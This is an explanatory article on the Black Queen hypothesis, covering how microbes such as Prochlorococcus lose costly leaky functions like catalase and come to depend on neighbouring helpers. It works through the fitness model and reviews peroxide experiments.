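# The Black Queen hypothesis: how organisms lose functions their neighbours supply and come to depend on them

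## What the Black Queen hypothesis says

The Black Queen hypothesis is a theory in evolutionary biology about how organisms come to depend on one another. Its central claim is that natural selection favours losing a function that consumes resources if other organisms nearby unavoidably supply its product. An organism that loses the function saves those resources and grows faster, but then depends on its neighbours for the product. J. Jeffrey Morris sketched the idea in his 2011 doctoral dissertation, and Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) developed it fully in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*. They wrote about microbes, which still provide most of the evidence.

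Morris and his co-authors wanted to explain why *Prochlorococcus*, a genus of photosynthetic ocean bacteria, outnumbers its rivals despite lacking a standard defence against hydrogen peroxide. It is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on the planet (Calfee, Bowden and Zinser, 2025, *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*). It lives in sunlit water, where light acting on dissolved organic matter produces hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic to cells. Many microbes break peroxide down with an enzyme called catalase, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost it. A few hours of sun on sterile seawater produce enough peroxide to kill a pure culture, but in the open ocean other microbes remove the peroxide first. Morris and his co-authors proposed that *Prochlorococcus* does so well partly because it no longer devotes resources to this defence.

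### The vocabulary

Gene loss happens when a mutation deletes or disables a gene, and biologists call either kind a loss-of-function mutation. In one long experiment, twelve separate populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* each lost a stretch of DNA that they needed to feed on the sugar ribose. The deletion raised their fitness by about 1%, enough for the mutants to outgrow their ancestor over time. Fitness means reproductive success, which for a microbe usually depends on its growth rate relative to a competitor. Mutations can also spread by genetic drift, which is change in gene frequencies by chance. If a single cell founds each day's new culture, the whole population inherits that cell's mutations, whether they are helpful or harmful.

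An auxotroph cannot make a compound it needs and has to take it up from outside, while a prototroph makes the compound itself. *Pelagibacter*, another very abundant ocean bacterium, is an auxotroph for reduced sulfur. It has lost the genes for making reduced sulfur from sulfate and lives on sulfur compounds released by phytoplankton (drifting photosynthetic microbes). Every other aerobic marine bacterium known in 2012 had those genes and was a prototroph for reduced sulfur.

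A function is leaky if part of its benefit escapes the cell that performs it. Peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that destroys the peroxide inside itself also lowers the peroxide level outside, which makes the cells around it safer. The safer water is a public good, something others can use whether or not they help make it. A helper is an organism that still performs the leaky function, such as *Alteromonas*, a bacterium that clears peroxide from the water around *Prochlorococcus*. *Prochlorococcus* is a beneficiary, an organism that has lost the function and relies on helpers.

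Helpers benefit their neighbours incidentally, as when *Alteromonas* protects itself from peroxide and the cells around it are protected too. Morris and colleagues describe helpers as passive, "perhaps the unlucky ones that were the slowest to change". Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, also count as leaks the by-products that cells release because they would be toxic if they built up, and the substances that cells secrete for use outside the cell, such as the polymers that hold a bacterial film together. Releasing a by-product may require no extra resources from the helper, but an organism that can take it up still saves some by no longer making its own.

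### Three ways to lose a gene

Plenty of genes disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with a helpful neighbour, and it matters to keep these cases apart.

One way to lose a gene is through drift in a small population. Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, give the textbook rule, which uses the product of the effective population size N (roughly, the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation) and the selection coefficient s (the fraction by which a mutation changes fitness). If N × s is greater than one, selection determines what happens to the mutation; if it is less than one, chance does. For example, a deletion that slows growth by a tenth of a percent has an s of 0.001. In a population of 100, the product is 0.1, and the deletion can spread by chance. In a population of a million, it is 1,000, and selection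 removes the deletion.

Bacteria that live inside insects are close to the first situation, because each new insect inherits only a small sample of them. Their genomes are among the smallest known. When researchers restarted *Salmonella* populations from a single cell every day in the laboratory, the bacteria also lost large amounts of DNA, often to their own harm. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* describes *E. coli* that evolved under strong genetic drift and lost genes in much the same pattern as the bacteria inside insects.

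A gene can also decay because the organism no longer needs its function. Selection then stops removing broken copies, so they accumulate. The leprosy bacterium, which lives inside immune cells, carries more than 1,000 pseudogenes, the broken remains of genes for respiration and other processes, according to *Interactions in the microbiome*. *A genomics approach reveals insights into the importance of gene losses* found that fruit bats, which eat little fat, have lost genes for digesting it.

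Selection can speed up gene loss. Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, examined spontaneous deletions in *Salmonella* and found that about a quarter of them raised fitness under at least one growth condition. A loss favoured by selection is therefore not necessarily a Black Queen loss. The *E. coli* populations that lost the ability to use ribose became fitter, but losing that ability does not make a cell depend on its neighbours.

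In Black Queen loss, an organism loses a function that it still needs but that other organisms perform. *Prochlorococcus*, for example, would die if other organisms did not remove peroxide. Selection favours the loss because performing the function uses resources. Hesse and O'Brien attribute the saving mainly to the protein that the cell no longer has to build, and give little credit to the shorter genome itself. The hypothesis goes beyond the older idea of streamlining, which holds that selection in nutrient-poor water favours small genomes that take few resources to maintain. Streamlining explains why saving resources benefits a cell, but not how the cell can lose a function it cannot live without.

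The three are hard to tell apart because each leaves a missing gene. Morris and colleagues argue that drift can hardly have driven the losses in *Prochlorococcus* because its populations are so enormous. A reasonable objection is that the rule about N × s assumes that mutation is rare, and Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe a rival account in which it was not. Some *Prochlorococcus* strains lack DNA repair genes, which probably raised their mutation rate. In a simple model with mutation rate μ, the fittest version of a gene settles at a frequency of 1 − μ/s as long as μ is smaller than s. Once μ exceeds s, that version disappears, however large the population. Genes that contribute only a little to fitness could then be lost even if selection did not favour a leaner cell.

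The rival account works best for genes of modest value, though, and a defence against a lethal poison has modest value only where neighbours are already removing the poison. So the neighbours would still help explain the missing catalase, even if the saving did not drive the loss. There is still the more general worry that most of the evidence, as Hesse and O'Brien wrote in 2024, comes from comparing genomes in retrospect. Such comparisons often cannot show whether a dependence began when an organism lost an ability or when it gained a new one, such as feeding on a neighbour's waste.

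### Why a black queen

In the card game Hearts, players try to take as few points as they can. The queen of spades is worth as many points as all the other cards combined, so much of the game is about making someone else take it. Someone has to, because the card stays in the deck. The hypothesis likens this card to an indispensable function that takes resources to perform and whose benefits leak to neighbours. Each lineage does better without the function, as long as another lineage nearby still performs it.

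The name also plays on the Red Queen hypothesis, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. The Red Queen is a chess piece, although Morris and his co-authors describe her as a playing card too. Van Valen used her to illustrate how species have to keep evolving because their enemies and competitors do. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* (Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten, 2015) gives an example from bacteria. Viruses that prey on bacteria hit the most successful strains hardest, so the genes for the surface receptors that let the viruses in should turn over quickly.

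In Black Queen evolution, an organism loses a function that its neighbours supply. It may then benefit from a neighbour's activity without harming the neighbour, or both may end up better off. Mas, Jamshidi and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the Black Queen Hypothesis*, suggest that the loss can come first and be the reason a partnership lasts, whereas some biologists had expected organisms to lose traits only within long, stable partnerships. Two species happen to live side by side, and one comes to depend on the other after losing the gene for a function that the other's activity covers.

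### The four conditions

Morris and colleagues list four features that their examples share:

- The product is expensive, in energy or in nutrients.
- Only a fraction of the community makes it.
- The function leaks enough for other species to use the product.
- The community needs the product, and not just the organisms that make it.

A mutant gains almost nothing by losing a function whose product takes few resources to make. If the product stays inside the cell, a mutant that stops making it goes without. If the community can do without the product, every lineage can stop making it and no helpers remain, which is why Mas and colleagues suspect that the hypothesis holds only for vital functions. The condition that only a fraction of the community makes the product differs from the others because it is also a result of the process, so a function that every species performs today might be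 one that none has lost yet.

Negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common, stops the process before every organism loses the function. While helpers are plentiful, a new beneficiary gets the product without using its own resources to make it. As beneficiaries multiply and helpers dwindle, the product runs short. A loss spreads only as long as the benefit of the saved resources is larger than the harm from any shortage.

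Nitrogen fixation is one of the examples in the 2012 paper. Organisms need nitrogen, but most cannot use nitrogen gas, and converting the gas into a usable form is among the most energy-intensive things a cell can do. In the oceans, the microbes that do this make up less than 1% of cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*. Some of the nitrogen they fix leaks out and feeds other organisms instead of passing to their descendants. It is less certain that those other organisms ever lost the ability to fix nitrogen. The family tree of the genes fits a common ancestor of all life that could fix nitrogen, in which case most lineages have since lost the ability. It also fits widespread transfer of the genes between lineages, in which case many species may never have had them and would have gained nothing by acquiring them.

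Siderophores are a somewhat better example. Iron dissolves poorly in water that contains oxygen, and many microbes secrete siderophores, molecules that bind iron and keep it dissolved. Other organisms can then take up this iron, including some that make no siderophores. Some bacteria that researchers had been unable to grow in the laboratory grew when cultured with siderophore producers. Among cyanobacteria, single-celled species rarely make siderophores, while filamentous species do so more often. Yet single-celled cyanobacteria are abundant in iron-poor parts of the ocean, which would be surprising if each species had to obtain iron on its own.

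### Shooting the moon

In Hearts, a player can also win by capturing every scoring card, including the queen of spades, a riskier strategy called shooting the moon. Morris and colleagues speculate that something similar happens in evolution, where a species that has become the helper for one function may tend to become the helper for other, unrelated functions.

In the hypothesis, the benefit of losing a function is the resources saved as a share of everything the cell uses. Suppose a function uses 10 units of iron. A cell that needs 1,000 units in all saves 1% by losing it. A cell that has already lost enough functions to need only 500 units saves 2%. Each loss increases the relative benefit of the next, so beneficiaries should lose functions faster and faster, while helpers, which need more resources in total, have less to gain from starting. If this continued far enough, most members of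 the community would be beneficiaries with low resource needs, and a few rarer lineages would perform most of the public functions. These helpers would be what ecologists call keystone species, whose importance far exceeds their numbers.

Being a helper also has advantages. A helper grows more slowly, but the community cannot do without it, which Morris and colleagues call "job security". Mas and colleagues propose that a species could benefit from becoming a helper, by acquiring the genes for a public good or by making more of one. Fullmer and colleagues use "shooting the moon", a term from the card game Hearts, for any cell that keeps all its leaky functions. They see an advantage for such a cell when a population shrinks to a few survivors, because it can start again alone, while a beneficiary probably cannot.

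They also describe the opposite outcome, which they call the strong version of the hypothesis. In this version, each lineage has lost some functions and kept others, so every cell helps others in some ways and benefits from them in others. The lineages can colonise a new habitat only if several arrive together. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* likewise notes that when there are several public goods, one lineage is unlikely to keep the genes for all of them.

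The disagreement depends on whether lineages lose each function independently of the others. If five functions leak and each lineage has an even chance of losing each one, only one lineage in 32 keeps all five, and the strong version seems to be the normal result. But the argument from budgets implies that losses cluster, since a lineage that has lost one function is likelier to lose another, and one that has lost none is likelier to keep them all. Clustering favours an outcome in which a few helpers keep every function. It is not yet known how strong this effect is in nature, and Fullmer and colleagues concede that finding out how often a complete set is missing will take many more genomes, from single cells and from whole populations.

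## When losing a function pays

Morris and colleagues expressed the idea as a comparison of two numbers. B is the share of a scarce resource that a cell saves by losing a function, and C is the share of its growth that it forgoes if it runs short of the function's product. A mutant that has lost the function spreads through its population when B is larger than C.

### Benefit, supply and cost

At any given time, one resource usually limits how fast a microbe can grow. Let QA be the amount of it that an ancestral cell needs in order to make a new cell, and QM the amount that the mutant needs. The benefit is the fraction saved:

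B = (QA − QM) / QA

If the ancestor needs 100 units of a resource to make a new cell and the mutant needs 95, then B, the fraction saved, is 0.05. When both take up the resource equally fast, the mutant collects enough sooner and so divides first.

The cost depends on how much of the function is still available to the mutant, which Morris and colleagues write as k:

k = k0 + the sum, over all strains i, of Ni × Li × ki

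Here k0 is any activity the mutant has kept, and the community supplies the rest. For each strain, Ni is the number of cells in a given volume, ki is the activity of one cell, and Li is the leakiness, the proportion of that activity that benefits others.

Suppose a mutant with no activity of its own lives among two other strains. The first has 1,000 cells per millilitre, each with 0.15 units of activity, of which 60% leaks, so it supplies 90 units. The second has 5,000 cells per millilitre, each with 0.01 units, of which 10% leaks, so it adds 5. The total, k, is 95, and most of it comes from the rarer strain.

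To get from k to C, Morris and colleagues assume that growth rises in a straight line with supply. Without any of the function, the mutant grows at a rate μ0, which may be zero. When k reaches kM, the mutant grows at its maximum rate, μM. In between, its growth rate μ is μ0 + (μM − μ0) × k/kM. The cost is the shortfall from the maximum, (μM − μ)/μM, and putting the straight line into that expression gives:

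C = (kM − k)(μM − μ0) / (μM × kM)

If the mutant cannot grow at all without the function, μ0 is zero and the formula simplifies to (kM − k)/kM, the fraction of the supply that is missing. In the example, if full growth takes 100 units, C is 0.05 and the mutant must save more than 5% of its limiting resource to spread. If it could still grow at half speed without the function, C would be 0.025.

The two fractions can be compared because both affect the growth rate. Needing less of the resource multiplies growth by 1/(1 − B), and the shortage multiplies it by 1 − C. The mutant outgrows its ancestor when the product of these two factors is above one, which happens exactly when B is larger than C.

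This condition is hard to meet when the saving is small. If a cell cannot live without the function, k has to be more than (1 − B) × kM, so with a saving of 0.2%, losing it helps only if the mutant still gets over 99.8% of what it needs for full growth. With a saving of 13%, anything above 87% is enough. D'Souza et al. (2014), in *Less is more*, measured roughly that growth advantage in bacteria that had stopped making an amino acid, a vitamin or a building block of DNA. But the straight line probably makes the condition too strict for some functions. If cells can tolerate a little of a toxin without harm, C stays at zero until k falls well below kM.

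### The iron in one enzyme

Morris and colleagues apply the condition to the loss of catalase in *Prochlorococcus*. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean. Morris, Johnson and colleagues had estimated in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* (2011) that losing it would lower the cell's iron needs by about 0.2%, so B is 0.002. C is zero as long as other microbes keep hydrogen peroxide levels low.

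At one doubling a day, the ancestor's growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per day. The mutant's advantage is B times that, about 0.0014 per day, so after t days the ratio of mutants to ancestors has multiplied by e to the power 0.0014t. The ratio starts at about one to 10^25, because Morris and colleagues put the world population at 10^25 cells. For the mutants to make up 99% of the population, it has to reach 99 to one:

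t = ln(99 × 10^25) / 0.0014 = 62.2 / 0.0014 ≈ 44,400 days

That is about 122 years, which the paper gives as fewer than 125. The mutants would stay below 1% of the population for the first century or so, then go from 1% to 99% in about 18 years. The time depends on the logarithm of the population size, so a population a thousand times smaller would take only 14 years less.

The 0.2% is the least certain number here. No *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by 2012 contained the gene, so Morris, Johnson and colleagues had no strain in which to count the enzyme. They started from *E. coli*, which has about 1,270 copies of an average protein, and scaled down to a cell with one-seventeenth the volume, which gave 75 copies, each with four iron atoms. If the ancestor had ten times as many, the takeover would take about 12 years, and with a tenth as many it would take more than 1,200.

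The calculation also applies only where iron limits growth. The 2011 estimates for other nutrients are lower, at 0.14% for phosphorus and 0.05% for nitrogen. The takeover would last about 175 years where phosphorus limits growth and about 490 years where nitrogen does.

The estimate also assumes that the whole saving turns into growth. Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*. They use a standard model of phytoplankton growth in which the growth rate is proportional to 1 − Qmin/Q, where Q is the amount of the limiting nutrient in the cell and Qmin is the amount at which growth stops. From this they derive an advantage per generation equal to the saving divided by Q, times the natural logarithm of 2. They studied nitrogen and phosphorus, but the same algebra with a 0.2% saving of iron gives 0.0014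 per generation, matching the earlier estimate. In their model the advantage is largest in starving cells, where Q is close to Qmin, and shrinks as the nutrient becomes more plentiful.

The calculation also treats the ocean as well mixed, so it leaves out the time currents would take to carry the mutants from one basin to another.

The first mutant could also die out by chance before it has many descendants. By a standard approximation, a new mutant's probability of avoiding this is about twice its advantage per generation, or 0.3% here, so several hundred would die out for each one that became established. The deletion could still spread in a population this large, because even if only one cell division in ten billion produced it, 10^15 new mutants would appear every day.

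Competition from other mutants is a bigger problem. Held, Klemmer and Lässig (2018) explain in *Survival of the simplest* that in populations that reproduce without mixing their genes, lineages with different useful mutations compete, and only one can take over. A lineage that is 0.14% better per generation could easily lose to one that is 1% better. But *Prochlorococcus* does pick up genes from other cells, which would weaken this effect somewhat.

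So 125 years is a poor estimate of how long the loss took. But even if the takeover took a hundred times longer, it would need only about 12,000 years, which is short in evolutionary terms.

### Where the saving comes from

A cell that loses a gene no longer has to copy the gene's DNA, make RNA from it, or build the protein. How much each step contributes to the total saving depends on how the saving is measured. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* lists energy, chemical elements, biomass and volume as possible measures.

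Building proteins takes a cell much more energy than making RNA or copying DNA. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* describes a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers had cut down to little more than the essentials. Over 105 minutes, the simulated cell used about 2,900 millimolar of ATP (which carries energy in cells) to build proteins, 500 to make RNA and 28 to copy DNA. Proteins therefore took about a hundred times as much energy as DNA, and the protein figure is an underestimate because the model left out one step in preparing the amino acids.

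DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, so deleting unused DNA helps a cell more in nutrient-poor water. Caceres and colleagues calculated the advantage of deleting 100 unused base pairs (the letters of the DNA code). It ranged from about one in a trillion per generation in the largest phytoplankton to about one in a million in the smallest. The gene for this catalase is about 2,200 base pairs long, so by their figures the DNA saved by deleting it would give an advantage of at most about 0.00002 per generation. The advantage from saving the enzyme's iron is about sixty times as large.

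Protein dominates the other savings, but the catalase protein contains no phosphorus, so the whole 0.14% phosphorus saving in the 2011 estimate has to come from the gene and its RNA copies. That saving is many times larger than the figures from Caceres and colleagues imply for a gene of that length, so it is probably best to treat it as a rough guess.

Some functions also take more genes than they seem to. Catalase, for example, needs a ring-shaped molecule called heme to hold its iron, and the cell has to make that too. *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts* puts the full set at 8 to 11 genes and 5,800 to 7,200 amino acids of protein, compared with 700 to 800 amino acids for the enzyme alone. A photosynthetic cell like *Prochlorococcus* can't drop all of these genes, because the early steps of making heme are also steps in making chlorophyll, so it has to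 keep most of the pathway.

Losing a function can also free raw material for other functions. *Cell Growth Model with Stochastic Gene Expression Helps Understand the Growth Advantage* describes a simulated cell with three pathways that share raw material and limit its growth. When the cell loses one pathway and imports the product instead, the other two each get 50% more material, and the cell divides faster, provided that it can import enough of the product.

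### Whether each loss makes the next one pay more

The formula for B shows how quickly losses should accelerate in beneficiaries. If a cell initially needs Q units and each loss saves q, then after n losses the next one brings a benefit of q/(Q − nq).

Each loss shrinks the organism's budget, so the next loss of the same size saves a larger share of what remains. For functions as small as catalase, the increase is tiny. The first loss saves 0.2% and the second 0.2004%, and it would take 250 such losses to double the saving from the next one. If each function used a tenth of the original budget, the second loss would save 11% and the fifth 17%.

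Other models have a similar feedback. Held and colleagues estimate the direct burden of an average gene, mostly from protein synthesis, at roughly one divided by the number of genes in the genome. That is 0.02% in a genome of 5,000 genes and 0.05% in one of 2,000, so it rises as genes are lost. Caceres and colleagues point out that the feedback also works in the other direction. A cell that gains a large piece of DNA needs more nutrients in total, which weakens selection against the next insertion.

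In the one direct test among these works, the gains from losing functions shrank as the bacteria lost more of them. D'Souza, Waschina and colleagues (2015), in *Plasticity and epistasis strongly affect bacterial fitness after losing multiple metabolic genes*, deleted the genes for making one, two or three amino acids from *E. coli* and measured how well the mutants competed.

Each further gene loss may bring a smaller benefit for several reasons. In the formula for B, the same resource stays scarce throughout, but once a cell has saved enough of it, another may start to limit growth. Each lost pathway also adds a compound that the cell has to import, any of which can limit growth. Held and colleagues describe a third effect, which builds up over long periods. In bacteria that do not mix their genes, harmful mutations in one gene can spread along with useful mutations in another. The resulting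 harm grows with the square of the number of genes, so removing a gene helps a large genome more than a small one.

D'Souza and colleagues also examined 1,432 bacterial metabolic networks, computer reconstructions of the reactions a species can carry out. Most pairs of auxotrophies occurred together more often than expected by chance. Accelerating losses or habitats that supply many compounds at once could produce that pattern, and the networks alone aren't enough to tell which did. The experiment is better evidence than the formula, at least for amino acids in *E. coli*. It is weaker evidence about iron in the open ocean, where the limiting resource is different.

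### Switching off and deleting

Many bacteria can switch a pathway off when its product is available. This saves most of the resources the pathway would use while neighbours supply the product, and the cell can start production again if they stop. This raises the question of why bacteria would ever delete a pathway.

But switching a gene off rarely saves as much as deleting it. The cell still copies the gene and makes the proteins that control it, and it usually makes a few enzyme molecules anyway. Suppose that switching catalase off saved 95% of the iron the enzyme uses. Deleting the gene would then save another 0.01% of the cell's iron, an advantage of about 0.00007 per generation. Caceres and colleagues put the effective population size of phytoplankton at around 10^7, which makes N × s about 700, far above the value of one at which selection starts to outweigh chance. Cells without the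 gene would still eventually take over, so long as the peroxide never rose.

A genetic switch that evolved in one environment can also work badly in another. In *Bacterial Adaptation through Loss of Function*, Hottes, Freddolino and colleagues (2013) broke genes at random in large collections of bacteria and grew the mutants under various conditions. Even when nutrients were extremely scarce, the bacteria could adapt substantially through broken genes alone, without new enzymes or sensors.

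An organism can lose a function and still keep the gene for it. D'Souza and Kost (2016), in *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, found that *E. coli* stopped making amino acids through mutations both in the genes for the enzymes and in the genes that regulate them. A regulatory mutation can shut down a pathway and leave its enzyme genes intact, so a search for missing genes could overlook the loss.

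The effect on fitness also depends on which gene breaks, and D'Souza et al. found that this was true even of genes in the same pathway. A likely reason is that a cell without the last enzyme of a pathway may keep making the earlier ones and use up raw material on compounds it cannot finish. Similarly, a small mutation could disable catalase without stopping its production. If the broken enzyme still took up its four iron atoms, the cell would lose its protection from peroxide without saving any iron.

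## Prochlorococcus and its missing catalase

There is good experimental evidence that *Prochlorococcus* cannot live near the ocean's surface today unless other microbes remove hydrogen peroxide. A separate claim is that it lost its catalase because those microbes were there. Nobody could observe that loss, so this claim has to rest on family trees and comparisons between living strains.

### Where the peroxide comes from and how cells remove it

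Peroxide forms in sunlit seawater when coloured organic matter absorbs light and passes electrons to dissolved oxygen, as McCullough, Bowden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species*. Rain also adds peroxide. On a voyage from Hawaii to Australia, Morris, Johnson and colleagues mostly measured peroxide concentrations between 0.075 and 0.15 µM (millionths of a mole per litre) in the ocean's surface mixed layer, where the water is stirred. The concentration soon fell below their detection limit of 0.01 µM beneath that layer.

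Peroxide reacts with dissolved iron to form hydroxyl radicals, which attack the fats in cell membranes. Electron microscope images of *Prochlorococcus* after a day in peroxide show holes in the cell envelope.

The gene *katG* encodes catalase-peroxidase, the catalase that *Prochlorococcus* lacks. Morris and colleagues describe it as probably cyanobacteria's main defence against peroxide from outside the cell. *Prochlorococcus* has peroxidases, which break down peroxide less efficiently, but *Genomic capacities for Reactive Oxygen Species metabolism across marine phytoplankton* found that some strains have lost every known gene for breaking it down.

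The function is leaky because, as catalase lowers the peroxide level inside a cell, more peroxide diffuses in from the surrounding water, and the enzyme destroys that too.

### Putting the peroxide back

Other bacteria were already known to help *Prochlorococcus* grow in dilute cultures. *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* tested whether they did so by removing hydrogen peroxide. The cultures started at about 100 cells per millilitre, in a medium that contained about 0.2 µM of peroxide after sterilisation. The helper was EZ55, a strain of *Alteromonas*.

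| What happened to the medium | Peroxide when *Prochlorococcus* went in | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | About 0.2 µM | Very poor |
| EZ55 was living in it | Low | Strong |
| EZ55 lived in it for 24 hours, then a filter removed the cells | Low | Strong |
| The same, and then the researchers added peroxide | About 0.2 µM | The benefit disappeared |

The last treatment is the most informative because it shows that EZ55's other effects were not enough without the removal of peroxide. If EZ55 had helped by releasing a vitamin, for example, the vitamin would still have been in the water when the peroxide went back in, but the cultures grew poorly anyway.

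But the ocean usually holds 10,000 to 100,000 *Prochlorococcus* cells per millilitre, far more than the 100 in these cultures. The difference matters because *Prochlorococcus* does remove a little peroxide. When 100,000 cells of one strain were present, 100 cells of another could grow, though more slowly than with EZ55. So the dilute cultures show how the help works without establishing that wild populations need it.

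The researchers collected surface water at 11 stations in the Pacific and Atlantic, where the peroxide level was about 0.1 µM, and filtered out the microbes. After 24 hours in sunlight, the level had risen to 0.8 µM on average, but it did not change significantly in samples kept in the dark. Cultures of all three types of *Prochlorococcus* that live in the mixed layer died at 0.8 µM, even when they started at 100,000 cells per millilitre. In one strain, over 99% of the cells disappeared within 48 hours. With a million EZ55 cells per millilitre, the same strains tolerated at least ten times as much peroxide.

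Concentrations varied widely around the average, which the paper gives as 0.8 ± 0.6 µM. Cultures lost many cells at 0.4 µM and above but few or none at 0.2 µM, so *Prochlorococcus* may have been able to survive in water from some stations. The bottles also received light equivalent to a depth of about five metres all day, while cells in the ocean move up and down through the mixed layer. Another experiment makes these objections less serious. The researchers added a chemical that slowly produces peroxide in the light, about 0.4 µM a day, and *Prochlorococcus* at natural densities died unless EZ55 was present. Cultures without EZ55 died even when the chemical produced only a quarter as much peroxide.

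### Helpers without catalase

The same group tested the role of catalase more directly by disabling it in the helper bacteria. On agar, the mutants stopped helping. In liquid, catalase mutants of EZ55 and of another bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, could still help. A third species lost its ability to help in liquid, but its mutant somehow raised peroxide above the level in sterile medium, so that result is hard to interpret. Purified catalase from cow liver helped less than live bacteria did, possibly because light breaks the enzyme down into something toxic.

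This complicates an account that depends on a single enzyme. The two mutants that still helped could also remove peroxide from liquid almost as well as before, probably because they had other enzymes for it. The leaky function is therefore the removal of peroxide, and *katG* is only one way to perform it. A species can lose *katG* and remain a helper, so a survey that counts catalase genes in seawater will miss some of the organisms that remove peroxide.

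A bacterium may have a catalase gene and still need catalase from outside. Researchers tried for years to grow pure cultures of *Nanopelagicales*, a group of freshwater bacteria with small genomes, and succeeded only when they added active catalase. One of the species has a *katG* gene, but according to *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts*, the enzyme it encodes does not work as a catalase.

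EZ55 also helps *Prochlorococcus* in ways other than removing peroxide. Lu, Plummer and colleagues (2026), in *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, studied dense cultures, in which *Prochlorococcus* can keep peroxide low by itself. These cultures still grew denser in medium that EZ55 had lived in. They did worse than usual in medium that *Prochlorococcus* had already used, unless EZ55 had treated the medium afterwards. *Prochlorococcus* seems to release something that harms its own cells, and EZ55 seems to neutralise that substance.

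In thin cultures, large molecules and vesicles (tiny membrane bubbles) from EZ55 were enough to start growth without living EZ55 cells. This material broke down peroxide. The 2011 experiments had found no such activity in filtered medium, but Lu and colleagues concentrated their medium about a hundredfold before testing it. If part of the help comes from enzymes that EZ55 releases, the leak may be easier to avoid than it seemed, because a cell could evolve to release less.

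### Rival phytoplankton as helpers

*Alteromonas* feeds on organic carbon, some of which *Prochlorococcus* supplies. Other phytoplankton compete with *Prochlorococcus* for nutrients. Calfee and colleagues tested whether these competitors also protect it. The team used two strains of *Synechococcus*, a close relative that has mostly kept catalase, and several picoeukaryotes, which are very small algae with a cell nucleus.

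To imitate rainfall, the researchers raised peroxide to 0.35 µM in one step. *Prochlorococcus* alone declined 100-fold. With *Synechococcus* at a natural density, the loss was about a tenth as large. With EZ55, there was no loss because the peroxide was gone by the first day.

A single peroxide dose of about 0.75 µM was harder to survive. From 100,000 *Prochlorococcus* cells per millilitre, about 1,000 remained on day five with *Synechococcus* and about 10,000 with picoeukaryotes. Roughly ten times as many cells survived when there were ten times as many helpers. In other cultures, the researchers added peroxide in steps over a day, as sunlight would. *Prochlorococcus* lost more than 99.9% of its cells when alone, about 90% alongside either kind of phytoplankton, and none alongside EZ55.

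Timing explains much of the difference. Calfee and colleagues exposed *Prochlorococcus* to peroxide for a set time and then added pyruvate, which destroys peroxide within minutes. At 0.4 µM, 60% of the cells survived 12 hours of exposure, 30% survived 24 hours and 6% survived 48 hours. At 0.6 µM, 12 hours of exposure killed 99%. The deaths took about two days to show. EZ55 removed all the peroxide within a day. The phytoplankton took several days, and by then most of the *Prochlorococcus* cells had already had a lethal exposure.

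EZ55 removed peroxide faster because its cells were more numerous. In the paper's estimates, one *Synechococcus* cell removes nearly as much peroxide as one *Alteromonas* cell, and one picoeukaryote removes more than three times as much. Each group's share of peroxide removal in the ocean therefore depends on how many active cells it has.

Calfee and colleagues multiplied the rates per cell by plausible cell concentrations. With 100,000 *Alteromonas*, 10,000 *Synechococcus* and 1,000 picoeukaryotes per millilitre, *Alteromonas* would account for about 89% of the hydrogen peroxide removal, *Synechococcus* 8% and picoeukaryotes 3%. With only 10,000 *Alteromonas*, the shares would be about 46%, 39% and 16%.

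In these estimates *Alteromonas* stands in for all the bacteria that feed on organic matter, many of which, including *Pelagibacter*, lack catalase. Some *Synechococcus* strains also lack it, and nobody has yet grown the most common picoeukaryotes. If only a tenth of the phytoplankton is active, the *Alteromonas* share rises back to 89% even at the lower number.

The totals are also a reason for caution, because the first of these imagined communities would remove only about 0.26 µM of hydrogen peroxide a day, while sunlight produces about 0.8 µM a day at the surface. Either real communities work faster, or production averaged over the whole mixed layer is much lower than at the surface. The finding that rivals can help is solid, but the percentages are closer to a range of possibilities than a measurement.

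### A model of cells and peroxide

McCullough and colleagues put the growth of the cells and the peroxide level into one model. P is the number of cells per millilitre and H is the concentration of peroxide:

dP/dt = μP − κPH

dH/dt = S − δH − φPH

In the first equation, cells multiply at a rate μ and die at a rate that rises with peroxide, where κ measures their sensitivity to it. In the second, peroxide enters the water at a rate S, decays by itself at a rate δ, and disappears faster when there are more cells, with each cell contributing an amount φ.

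The researchers estimated κ and φ for each of several species separately. After a dose of 0.4 µM, φ for *Prochlorococcus* was too small to distinguish from zero, while the species with catalase removed far more hydrogen peroxide per cell. The estimate of sensitivity, κ, was fairly precise only for *Prochlorococcus* in the dosed cultures; every other estimate of κ ranged over a factor of a hundred or more. The data came from the experiments of Calfee and colleagues, so the model quantifies those results but isn't independent evidence for them.

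The equations can still be used to calculate how much help *Prochlorococcus* needs. A population grows only when H is below μ/κ. If helpers do nearly all the removal, peroxide settles where production equals removal, at H = S/(φP), with φ and P now referring to the helpers. With S at 0.8 µM a day, keeping H at 0.1 µM requires φP to be 8 per day, which means the helpers must remove eight times the peroxide present in the water every day. This is an extrapolation, because McCullough and colleagues have not yet tested the model on mixed cultures.

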